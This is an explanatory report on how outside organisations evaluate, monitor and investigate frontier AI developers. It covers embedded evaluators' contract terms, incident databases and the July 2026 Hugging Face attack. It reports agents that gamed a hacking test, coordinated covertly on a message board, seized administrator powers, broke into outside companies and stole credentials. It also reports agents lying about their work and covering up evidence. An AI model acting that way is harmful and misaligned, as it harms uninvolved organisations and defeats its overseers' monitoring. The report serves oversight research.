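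Apollo will have six people working within OpenAI for four months. They will assess four of OpenAI's claims about subversion, meaning a model covertly working against its developers' intentions. The claims are that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. OpenAI will provide selected unreleased models, training data, records of flagged behaviour and researchers who can explain them. Apollo plans two reports, each listing the questions it couldn't assess.

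OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Stricter terms apply to what Apollo learns in conversations with OpenAI staff, which it can publish only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

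Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a month. Apollo can report this if the logs show the gap. Otherwise it needs OpenAI's confirmation, and without that it can say only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and that this limits the conclusions. The rule keeps rumours out of the reports, but it also lets OpenAI keep out facts that employees know and nobody wrote down. Learning such facts is one of the main reasons to talk to employees.

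METR has a narrower task at OpenAI than at Anthropic. It will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. METR decides what to look for within that run, and can examine saved versions of the model and the monitoring records. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this task is "less expansive" than METR's proposal for a broad survey. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled its scope.

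Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in a model's development. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the six-week review with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, when Transluce would also learn how test results affect decisions to release a model.

Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

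The table applies the five questions to all seven arrangements. "Unclear" means that the companies' public descriptions leave the point open.

| Reviewer | Who selects | Who pays | Who sets the scope | Who may edit or block publication | Other business |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | Largely METR, outside the excluded subjects | Anthropic can make narrow redactions but has no veto | Free use of Anthropic's models |
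| SecureBio at Anthropic | Anthropic | Unclear | Anthropic, for one chapter | Anthropic must approve | None apparent |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Unclear | Anthropic, probably, as for other new partners | Parent company runs a joint business group with Anthropic |
| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI | Unclear | Both, by agreement | OpenAI can redact, and must confirm some of what employees say | None apparent |
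| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI | METR's donors | Both agree on the run; METR sets priorities within it | OpenAI can redact | Free use of OpenAI's models |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI | Unclear | Both, by agreement | OpenAI can redact; no results on internal-only models | None apparent |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | OpenAI | Unclear | Both, by agreement | OpenAI can redact | OpenAI reportedly considered buying it |

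The developer selects the reviewer in every row of the table. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the outside team and chooses which employees the team may speak to. According to the magazine, OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property.

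METR has the same donors and reputation in both of its rows in the table, yet it is freer at Anthropic than at OpenAI, so an evaluator's independence has to be judged separately for each contract.

### The September pledge

On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in bringing in outside evaluators and promised them "employee-like access". Many safety researchers think the November agreements fall well short of this.

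Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to OpenAI's employees. None of the four has access to OpenAI's internal Slack, the chat program staff use to discuss their work. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. thezvi objects that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which he regards as an embedded evaluator's main job.

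Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed in the autumn, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". The other two, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, also think OpenAI is retreating from it. All three have a grievance against the company, but they also saw its dealings with evaluators from the inside. Balesni recalls watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during his last week there. He asked colleagues why they were having these conversations at all, given what Altman had promised, and says nobody had a good answer.

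OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It adds that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who now leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, says evaluators get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

OpenAI is right that standards are lacking, but Anthropic had none either when it gave METR much wider access a month earlier. A better defence is that a narrow study can be more useful than a vague one. Apollo's four claims are specific enough for readers to tell later whether Apollo managed to assess them. A narrow study still isn't what Altman promised, though. The second Transluce assessment will be an early sign of whether access deepens, because it is supposed to reach OpenAI's release decisions.

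### Control over what evaluators publish

Before the autumn, developers had considerable influence over METR's reports. In June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's report on testing GPT-5.6 Sol, a requirement METR disclosed at the top of the report (METR, 2026). For Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, but METR approved the final text.

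The summer test of OpenAI's monitoring system had stricter terms. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future.

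In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". But two people with knowledge of the negotiations told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. By 8 October, one person said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed. Anthropic announced METR's terms a week later.

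The companies were worried that evaluators would take their secrets to competitors. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the embedded teams as they worked, and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Extending that ban to whole organisations would have been a serious loss because there are so few evaluators, but METR's agreements with both companies suggest that nobody did so.

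Anthropic told Reuters that "significant control" did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

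The freedom that OpenAI's answer leaves evaluators depends on what counts as confidential. Reuters saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, and OpenAI's published contract extracts define even an assessor's findings as confidential. With a definition that broad, a developer could use the confidentiality clause to block publication of the findings, even without a formal veto.

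The worry about secrets has some basis, because evaluators can also lose information by accident. METR disclosed on its *Updates* page in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which covered only public models, and had later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

In September the evaluators set out minimum conditions in an open letter, which more than 200 researchers have signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They ask for independent control of their findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. They also argue that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the developer it assesses. On 14 October METR added further proposals, such as private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about any redactions or limits on access.

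Anthropic's terms for METR satisfy much of this, but its arrangement with Accenture conflicts with the clause on other business. OpenAI's list of approved employees is hard to reconcile with private interviews. The signatories aren't entirely disinterested, since a rule against other business would help small specialist evaluators compete with large consulting firms for work. The rule is still sensible, and financial auditors have long worked under similar restrictions.

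### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators rely on employees to tell them where to look. Von Arx says employees "help you find your blind spots". This is why the dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and Wang at the start of October worried people outside OpenAI as well as inside it.

The three researchers OpenAI fired all worked on safety, and two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was METR's main technical contact. He says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "[T]alking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reprints. He believes the real reason was that he had warned for several months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

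Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. In a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, the three fired researchers say he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

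OpenAI's research leaders gave a different account on 9 October, in a statement that appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three described in their letter. They denied the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said OpenAI remained committed to embedding outside assessors. They didn't specify what the three had done, saying employment matters are generally private.

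Both sides describe a dispute about information, which in the case of two of the three people dismissed had gone to outside evaluators. They disagree about whether anyone shared something they shouldn't have, and whether that was the real reason for the dismissals. Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this without seeing the results of its investigation.

The dispute affects other employees whoever is right. Balesni says that former colleagues are afraid to speak and worry that OpenAI will search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. An employee with those fears will probably not be reassured to learn that Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can talk. OpenAI could protect both its secrets and its staff by writing down what employees may tell an evaluator and promising not to punish anyone who follows those rules.

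KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Balesni feared OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR. Korbak feared the same. OpenAI still included METR among the four organisations in November, but gave it a smaller task than it had wanted.

### The argument from independence

The usual case for outside reviewers assumes that insiders gain by understating risk, that outsiders don't, and that outsiders see enough to judge the risk. If all three assumptions hold, the public should give more weight to an outsider's assessment than to the developer's.

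It is fairly clear that companies can gain by understating risk. A bad finding can delay a release or frighten investors, and both OpenAI and Anthropic may soon go public at very high valuations. Individual employees have less incentive to understate risk. Korbak, Balesni and Wang, who were also insiders, say they pressed OpenAI to take risks more seriously. A developer can also lose a great deal if it understates a risk and an accident follows, although that loss is uncertain and comes later.

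Outside reviewers see enough under some arrangements but not others. METR's staff at Anthropic can probably judge most questions about risk, but an evaluator who can't read the company's Slack or speak freely to engineers must rely largely on material the company selects. Even the best current reviews would rank low on the assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose.

The premise that outsiders have nothing to gain is the weakest of the three. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor has to ask whether she will lose business after an unfavourable report. Refusing payment doesn't solve this, because unpaid evaluators still depend on the developer for access. METR and Redwood stood by their findings on the Hugging Face attack and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. But they also said they had worried about deterring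 developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report. Few auditors would admit this, and it is to their credit that they did, but readers still received a slightly different report from the one METR and Redwood would have written without that worry.

Outsiders may also have reasons to exaggerate. A non-profit whose donors worry about AI has some incentive to find worrying things. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and other critics argue that METR isn't truly independent of Anthropic, because METR came from the AI safety movement and Anthropic has ties to it. None of the five questions would reveal a shared outlook. METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk reports is evidence against simple favouritism, but weaker evidence against a shared outlook, since people who expect AI to speed up research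 may be quicker to see signs of it.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

No one has tested experimentally how payment and selection affect AI evaluators, but researchers have tested how they affect pollution auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year field experiment with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

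Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Private auditors visited each plant three times a year, took samples of its air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, although auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

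Duflo and colleagues studied 473 plants and put a random half of them under new rules. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

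Late in the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. At these plants, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The new rules cut such false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself, they found more truthful reporting at plants that had neither chosen nor paid the firm, so the improvement didn't come from finding more honest people. The plants responded by cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties, cleaned up.

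So being an outsider is not enough to make a reviewer report truthfully, but better terms can make a large difference. The experiment can't show which of the new terms mattered most, because Duflo and colleagues introduced them together. They argue that the terms support each other, since higher pay without checks, for example, would leave plants free to bribe the auditor. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

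Back-checks could work for only some findings about AI. A second team can measure the same chimney with the same instrument, but no instrument can measure whether the risk of a catastrophe is "very low". A second evaluator could still check narrower findings by rerunning a test of dangerous abilities or counting again how often a jailbreak succeeds.

Random assignment would be harder. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and more of them wanted the work than the researchers needed. But only a handful of organisations can assess a frontier developer, and they have different skills, so it would make no sense to assign Goodfire to a review of biological weapons. A developer would also have to open its most sensitive systems to an organisation it hadn't chosen.

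The plants also had a regulator that could close them or cut off their water and electricity. Duflo and colleagues think the plants cut pollution because they expected the regulator to receive more reliable reports. AI developers, by contrast, agreed to outside evaluation in a voluntary accord that doesn't specify how the reviews should work.

The bias is also likely to take a different form. Some of Gujarat's auditors reported numbers they had apparently never measured, and there is no sign that METR or Apollo has done anything similar. An AI evaluator who wants to keep her access is more likely to soften a sentence or postpone an awkward question, which a back-check of her test scores would not catch.

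Central payment should be easier to copy, and Anthropic already says it favours pooled or government funding. Lawmakers have concentrated on licensing instead. Fathom, a policy non-profit, wants governments to license independent organisations to verify developers' safety. In September 2026 California's governor signed two bills along these lines, one of which creates a register of AI auditors. A licence may keep out incompetent evaluators, but the auditors in Gujarat were all certified before the experiment began and still filed false reports for the plants that chose and paid them.

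## Monitoring AI systems from outside the developer

An audit finding about an AI system can be out of date within days or weeks, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to add continuous automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest, such as a product's configuration. Outsiders do hardly any such monitoring today. Instead, they mostly test the developer's own monitors, study samples of past usage, and collect public reports of AI systems going wrong.

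### What monitoring requires

Suppose the shop from the earlier examples hires an outside firm to monitor its customer agent. A one-off test can use invented customers, but monitoring requires the real conversations as they happen, including the names, addresses and complaints of people who thought they were dealing only with the shop. The shop could share only the conversations its own software flags, but then the firm would never see what that software misses.

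The firm also has to judge quickly, because an agent can issue hundreds of refunds in a few minutes. Suppose a very large shop's agent has a million conversations a day, and ten of them leak somebody's data. A good monitor might catch nine of the ten but wrongly flag one in a thousand of the rest, or about 1,000 conversations. Fewer than one in a hundred alarms would be real, and people would have to sort through them while the agent keeps running. Privacy checks add to the delay. If a lawyer has to clear each batch of conversations before it leaves the shop, the firm will learn of a leak long after it happened.

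An outside monitoring firm has to know what normal behaviour looks like to tell real alarms from false ones. Forty refunds in an hour may be fraud, or the shop may have recalled a faulty kettle that morning, which its staff would know. At a frontier developer, the firm would need to know things such as which experiments are running and how engineers use unannounced models, and the developer will regard much of that as a trade secret.

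An alarm also achieves little unless somebody can stop the agent. If the outside firm can switch the agent off, a false alarm on a busy Saturday may cost the shop a day's sales, and the shop will want compensation. If the firm leaves the agent running during a real leak, the customers may want compensation too. A sensible firm would charge a lot for that responsibility or refuse it. The firm could reduce its liability by agreeing only to phone the shop, but the leak would then continue until somebody answered.

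### Live systems and the developers' own monitors

No frontier developer appears to have handed the live monitoring of its models to an outside organisation, though there may be unannounced contracts. Goodfire's agreement to help OpenAI monitor training runs is probably the closest public example, but it covers models in training, not the ones customers use. METR's pilot assessment of four developers' internal agents covered only 16 February to 16 March 2026.

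Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that monitoring should not be a weak point. After agents escaped from tests and reached real systems in the summer of 2026, developers quickly tightened their restrictions, but in Verma's view the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what the models can do.

There is more evidence of outsiders testing monitors, but it comes from very few exercises. METR reported in March 2026 that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found new weaknesses. The three-week test at OpenAI later that year also found new weaknesses.

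In such a test, the testers can supply the misbehaviour themselves, so they don't need customers' conversations. They can take weeks, because nothing depends on a quick answer, and they don't need the power to switch anything off. But they can't tell from the test how much real misbehaviour got past the monitor last month.

Monitors also depend on accurate records of what an agent did. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* had listed 44 cases by June 2026 in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Many involved deception, but no agent took effective steps to disable a monitor or erase evidence from its logs. By October METR warned that AI systems had started to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and it urged companies to protect their recording tools as carefully as other critical security systems. An outsider watching live data would be as easy to fool as the developer's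 staff if an agent had altered the logs they both relied on.

### Samples of past usage

In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups study how people use Claude: a Stanford laboratory that works on language technology, an Oxford laboratory that studies how people process information, and METR. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes the arrangement, which the company believes was the first of its kind to lead to public, independent studies. Each group analysed about 250,000 conversations from April and May without being able to read any of them.

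The researchers studied conversations through a privacy filter called Anthropic Insights, formerly Clio. A researcher writes a fixed set of questions, such as whether Claude pushes back against the user at any point, and Claude reads each conversation and answers them. If a question has set answers, the software counts them. If it is open-ended, the software groups similar answers and Claude writes a short description of each group. The software removes groups that contain too few conversations or accounts, and Anthropic's staff check the remaining descriptions. The researcher then receives those descriptions and the number of conversations in each group.

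Most obviously, the filter hides the text, so a researcher can't check whether Claude misunderstood it. The groups first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that they could read. But people use WildChat more casually, and some questions that worked well there gave misleading results on Claude's data. Anthropic's own researchers deal with this by rewording their questions over several weeks. The outside groups couldn't, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that the company withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected bad wording had made them misleading.

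For monitoring, it matters more that the filter hides rare events, because a monitor exists largely to find them. If Claude deleted a user's files and then lied about it in a dozen of the 250,000 conversations, the software might drop that group for being too small or merge it with a larger one about something else.

Anthropic asked privacy specialists at Imperial College London to spend two weeks trying to identify users from the results. They identified no one, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to set a much higher minimum group size in future studies, which will protect users better but also hide more of the rare behaviour.

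The samples included no conversations from Anthropic's Team or Enterprise customers, or from companies that build Claude into their own products through its API. A shop that built its customer agent on Claude would normally be in the last group, so the studies could not have covered it.

Anthropic also removed descriptions of how users had got around its safeguards, though it left in most descriptions of what they had tried to do. It told the researchers about each removal and gave a brief reason. The removals affected between 1.8 and 3.3 per cent of the groups of answers in each study. They seem justified because the results are public, but those groups would have been the most useful to anyone who wanted to know how well the safeguards work.

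The filter hides rare problems and can exaggerate common ones. Anthropic found that when asked to name a fault in every conversation, Claude will name one, however trivial. The instructions for describing groups also favour clear statements of harm, so a group of conversations in which Claude merely agreed with people may get the label "uncritical sycophancy". Running the software twice on the same conversations produces different groups. Anthropic therefore advises researchers not to use the groups to measure how often a harm occurs.

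Within these limits, the researchers had considerable freedom. Anthropic could review their work only for accuracy, users' privacy, its own confidential information and details that would help people misuse Claude. It could not object to a conclusion for being embarrassing. But it chose groups it already knew and had the final say over which data to share.

The Stanford group found that over half of the conversations with Claude involved consequential work, such as legal or financial questions, a larger share than earlier research had suggested. METR's early results suggest that newer models save programmers more time. Both findings are useful, and a developer might not have published them in the same form, but neither would have helped anyone spot a problem in progress. Anthropic began the partnerships in February, and the groups had about 60 days to analyse their results. The company published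 its account in August, describing the process as slow and expensive.

### Incident databases

Outsiders can collect public reports of AI systems causing harm without anyone's permission. The AI Incident Database opened to the public in November 2020, modelled on similar collections in aviation and computer security. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, runs it. Anyone can submit a report of harm or near harm. Editors decide what belongs in the database, give each incident a number and a title, and group reports of the same event.

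*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the editors added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, bringing the numbering to 1618. They had added 108 in the three months to January. Atherton, the lead editor, explains that some of the new entries came from working through older news, so the increase doesn't mean that harm rose by a third. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, because he noticed reports of fake videos around its election and then searched the local press for earlier cases. His search preserved incidents that the international press had mostly ignored, but it would badly mislead anyone who used the database to compare countries.

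Editors are also slow. The summer's batch includes a wrongful arrest from 2021, and several incidents involving agents in late July missed the cut-off. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes an attempt to speed up classification by using language models to sort the database's reports under five schemes. No person checks each result, so the team tested eight models against expert reviewers. Faster sorting doesn't help with events that nobody has reported.

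AIAAIC, another independent collection, has a wider scope because it covers "incidents and controversies" involving AI, algorithms and automation. The broadest collection is the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Its software searches the news, groups articles about the same event and uses AI to write the summaries and labels. In November 2026 the monitor contained about 18,935 entries, up from about 17,991 some six weeks earlier.

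The OECD's total is so high partly because it includes hazards, events that could plausibly lead to harm. One entry is a forecast that Germany will lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years, and another is Norway's decision to restrict new data centres. The way the software counts news stories can also make a large problem look small. For example, OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) is a single entry about a study of nearly 700 incidents.

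### Searching public posts

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, published that study as *Scheming in the wild* (2026). They were looking for scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. News reports rarely cover such behaviour unless somebody gets hurt. But users, many of them programmers, often post screenshots on X that show an agent ignoring an instruction or lying about its work.

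Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected 3,391,950 posts from the five months to 12 March 2026. A cheap language model discarded about 95 per cent of them, leaving 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored each of those out of nine for how convincingly it showed scheming or related behaviour. The researchers kept the 895 posts that scored five or more and merged reports of the same event, which left 698 incidents.

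No incident scored nine, and one scored eight. In that incident, an agent published a blog post attacking a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used piece of free software, after he rejected a change it had offered. Almost three-quarters of the incidents scored only five, which means the evidence was incomplete, the behaviour was minor or the report was in some doubt.

Two people rated 52 posts to check the scoring, and Claude agreed with their combined view slightly better than they agreed with each other. This is encouraging, but the researchers had picked the 52 posts to include plenty of real examples, which were rare among the full 183,420. If Claude wrongly accepted one in 400 of the full set, about 460 of the 895 reports would be false, or about half. Some screenshots may also be fake, although the researchers told Claude to mark down jokes, advertisements and implausible claims.

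Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while posts that passed the first filter rose by a factor of only 1.7, so more posting about the subject doesn't by itself explain the increase. People may have been using more agents and giving them more to do. Nobody outside the developers knows how many agents were running, so outsiders can't tell whether a typical agent became more likely to misbehave.

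The think tank now runs this search continuously as the Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from UK AISI. Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) reports that the observatory counted 158 incidents in June and 306 in July. News of the attack on Hugging Face also broke in July and may have made people quicker to notice and report strange behaviour. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) describes a milder case in which an Australian's personal agent removed another gym member from a popular class's waiting list to get its user a place.

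The observatory thinks its figures are too low, because it counts only incidents that somebody noticed and posted on X. The total probably is too low, even if some of the individual reports are wrong. The AI Incident Database put only 11 of its 148 summer entries under agents and cybersecurity.

| Collection | Who or what selects the cases | Size |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Editors, from news and submitted reports | Numbering had reached 1618 by July 2026 |
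| OECD monitor | Software, from news | About 18,935 incidents and hazards in November 2026 |
| Loss of Control Observatory | Language models, from posts on X | 1,664 incidents in 2026, as of late August |
| METR's catalogue of agent incidents | METR | 44 incidents by June 2026 |

Shaffer Shane and colleagues hope that searches like theirs could eventually alert a government within minutes, whereas a database may take weeks. Faster alerts would help, but the observatory can detect only what users notice and choose to share, and it has no power to stop an agent. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026) reports that the observatory has asked AI companies to monitor for serious incidents themselves and disclose them.

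## Incident response and outside investigation

Incident response has six phases: detection, containment, notification, investigation, repair and publication. Outsiders can do some of this work well, but they can hardly do other parts of it at all. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a good case to study because OpenAI, Hugging Face and a team of outside investigators have each described it.

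### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit security holes in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and relied on isolated computing environments to contain them. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets cannot be broken in the way the instructions require.

Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR and Redwood Research. They found they could leave each other messages on an internal server meant only to supply software. About 1,200 agents used this message board between 8 and 13 July, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to try to learn how the test's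 automatic scorer worked.

The agents could already produce the right answers, but they expected the scorer to check the records of their work and reject any answer they had got by cheating. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

Hugging Face was the most affected. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran their own code on 41 production "workers", the programs that process data users upload. They also took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models or datasets. The agents also broke into an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running, and used someone's account at another, unnamed company to store stolen material. They got into OpenAI's research systems too, though OpenAI reports no effect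 on its customers' data.

Hugging Face was the first to make the incident public, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July. The disclosure reported that an autonomous AI system had broken in, but the company didn't know whose system it was. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

On 20 July, while investigating strange activity in its own systems, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored. It asked Hugging Face to cancel them and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them after the break-in. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this is how OpenAI found out it was responsible for the break-in. OpenAI (2026) announced its agents' role on 21 July.

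OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 27 June a security tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the software server as a message board, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' activity knocked the server out, and OpenAI found that they had gained administrator powers over it. The company rebuilt the server and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the public internet within about a day.

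### What outsiders can do in each phase

An outside organisation can detect an incident that reaches its own systems. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, six days before the alarm that led OpenAI to investigate. But Hugging Face has a security team and AI tools that sort its alerts, and many victims have neither. Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into three organisations during hacking tests, and reported that neither of the two it managed to reach had noticed.

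Responders can contain an incident only if they control the systems involved. Hugging Face could secure its own systems, but it could not stop the agents, which were still running at OpenAI and went on attacking OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI's alarm went off at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. By 14:43 agents were reading a store of 956 passwords, keys and other secrets, and at 17:37 staff began to stop the runs. Over the following hours they removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 sections of the server that agents had used for messages. An outside firm would have needed administrator powers over OpenAI's research network to do this, and enough knowledge of the network to avoid destroying months of other people's work. Few companies would give an outsider those powers, and an attacker who compromised the firm would gain them too.

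A victim can tell the police and the public about an incident without anyone's permission, as Hugging Face did. But only the developer has the agents' full records, so only the developer can work out who else the agents reached. Victims that haven't noticed anything depend entirely on the developer to tell them.

An investigation benefits from people who were not involved in the incident. Those who decided on 27 June to let the run continue, or who worked beside them, are badly placed to judge that decision. Investigators also don't need the power to switch anything off, and they can usually take longer than the people containing an attack. However, outsiders misread things that insiders know. METR's team thought for some time that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared all over the message board, was a stage in one of the agents' projects, when it was actually an agent's name.

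Safeguards on commercial models can also obstruct victims who investigate an attack. When Hugging Face tried to use leading commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers, the safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish someone studying an attack from someone planning one. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, on its own machines. METR's team ran into the same kind of safeguard a few weeks later, but OpenAI switched it off for them. Developers could offer victims the same exemption, but they would have to verify them within hours.

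Outsiders can make some repairs. JFrog, which makes the software on the server, worked with OpenAI to test patches for the vulnerabilities the agents had found, and the security firm CrowdStrike advised on improvements. Only OpenAI could change how it trains and monitors its models. It is also writing a protocol on which kinds of misbehaviour staff must escalate and who may decide to pause a run. The lack of such a protocol may help explain the advice on 27 June, when responders saw most of what was happening and treated it as tolerable.

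What an organisation can publish depends on who owns the evidence. Hugging Face published what it had found in its own systems, but METR could publish only what OpenAI allowed, because the evidence belonged to OpenAI.

### Three researchers at OpenAI

Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, investigated with Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt. They agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July and started work there that evening. As usual, METR took no fee but used the developer's models for free. This time, that usage was worth about $400,000.

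The terms listed seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question. The inquiry formally covered 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the records dated from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July, which is close to what the researchers could examine.

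OpenAI originally planned for the researchers to have two days. They started with about 80 transcripts, the step-by-step records of what each agent thought and did. They asked for more and got another 200 or so, but did not receive the complete message board until late on the last day. In their draft, they warned that they could not draw confident conclusions. OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August, and again on 15 and 16 August.

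During the second visit, the researchers tested whether they had the right transcripts by taking 100 random messages from the board and trying to find the agent that had written each. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the researchers could match only three of these to an agent. OpenAI later searched harder and matched six. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity. OpenAI had picked the transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, which missed most of the agents involved.

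For the third visit, OpenAI supplied almost 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The researchers repeated their test and this time found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and a likely author for six more. One miss in 100 is good evidence that the new set covered at least 95 per cent of messages, although many transcripts had small gaps.

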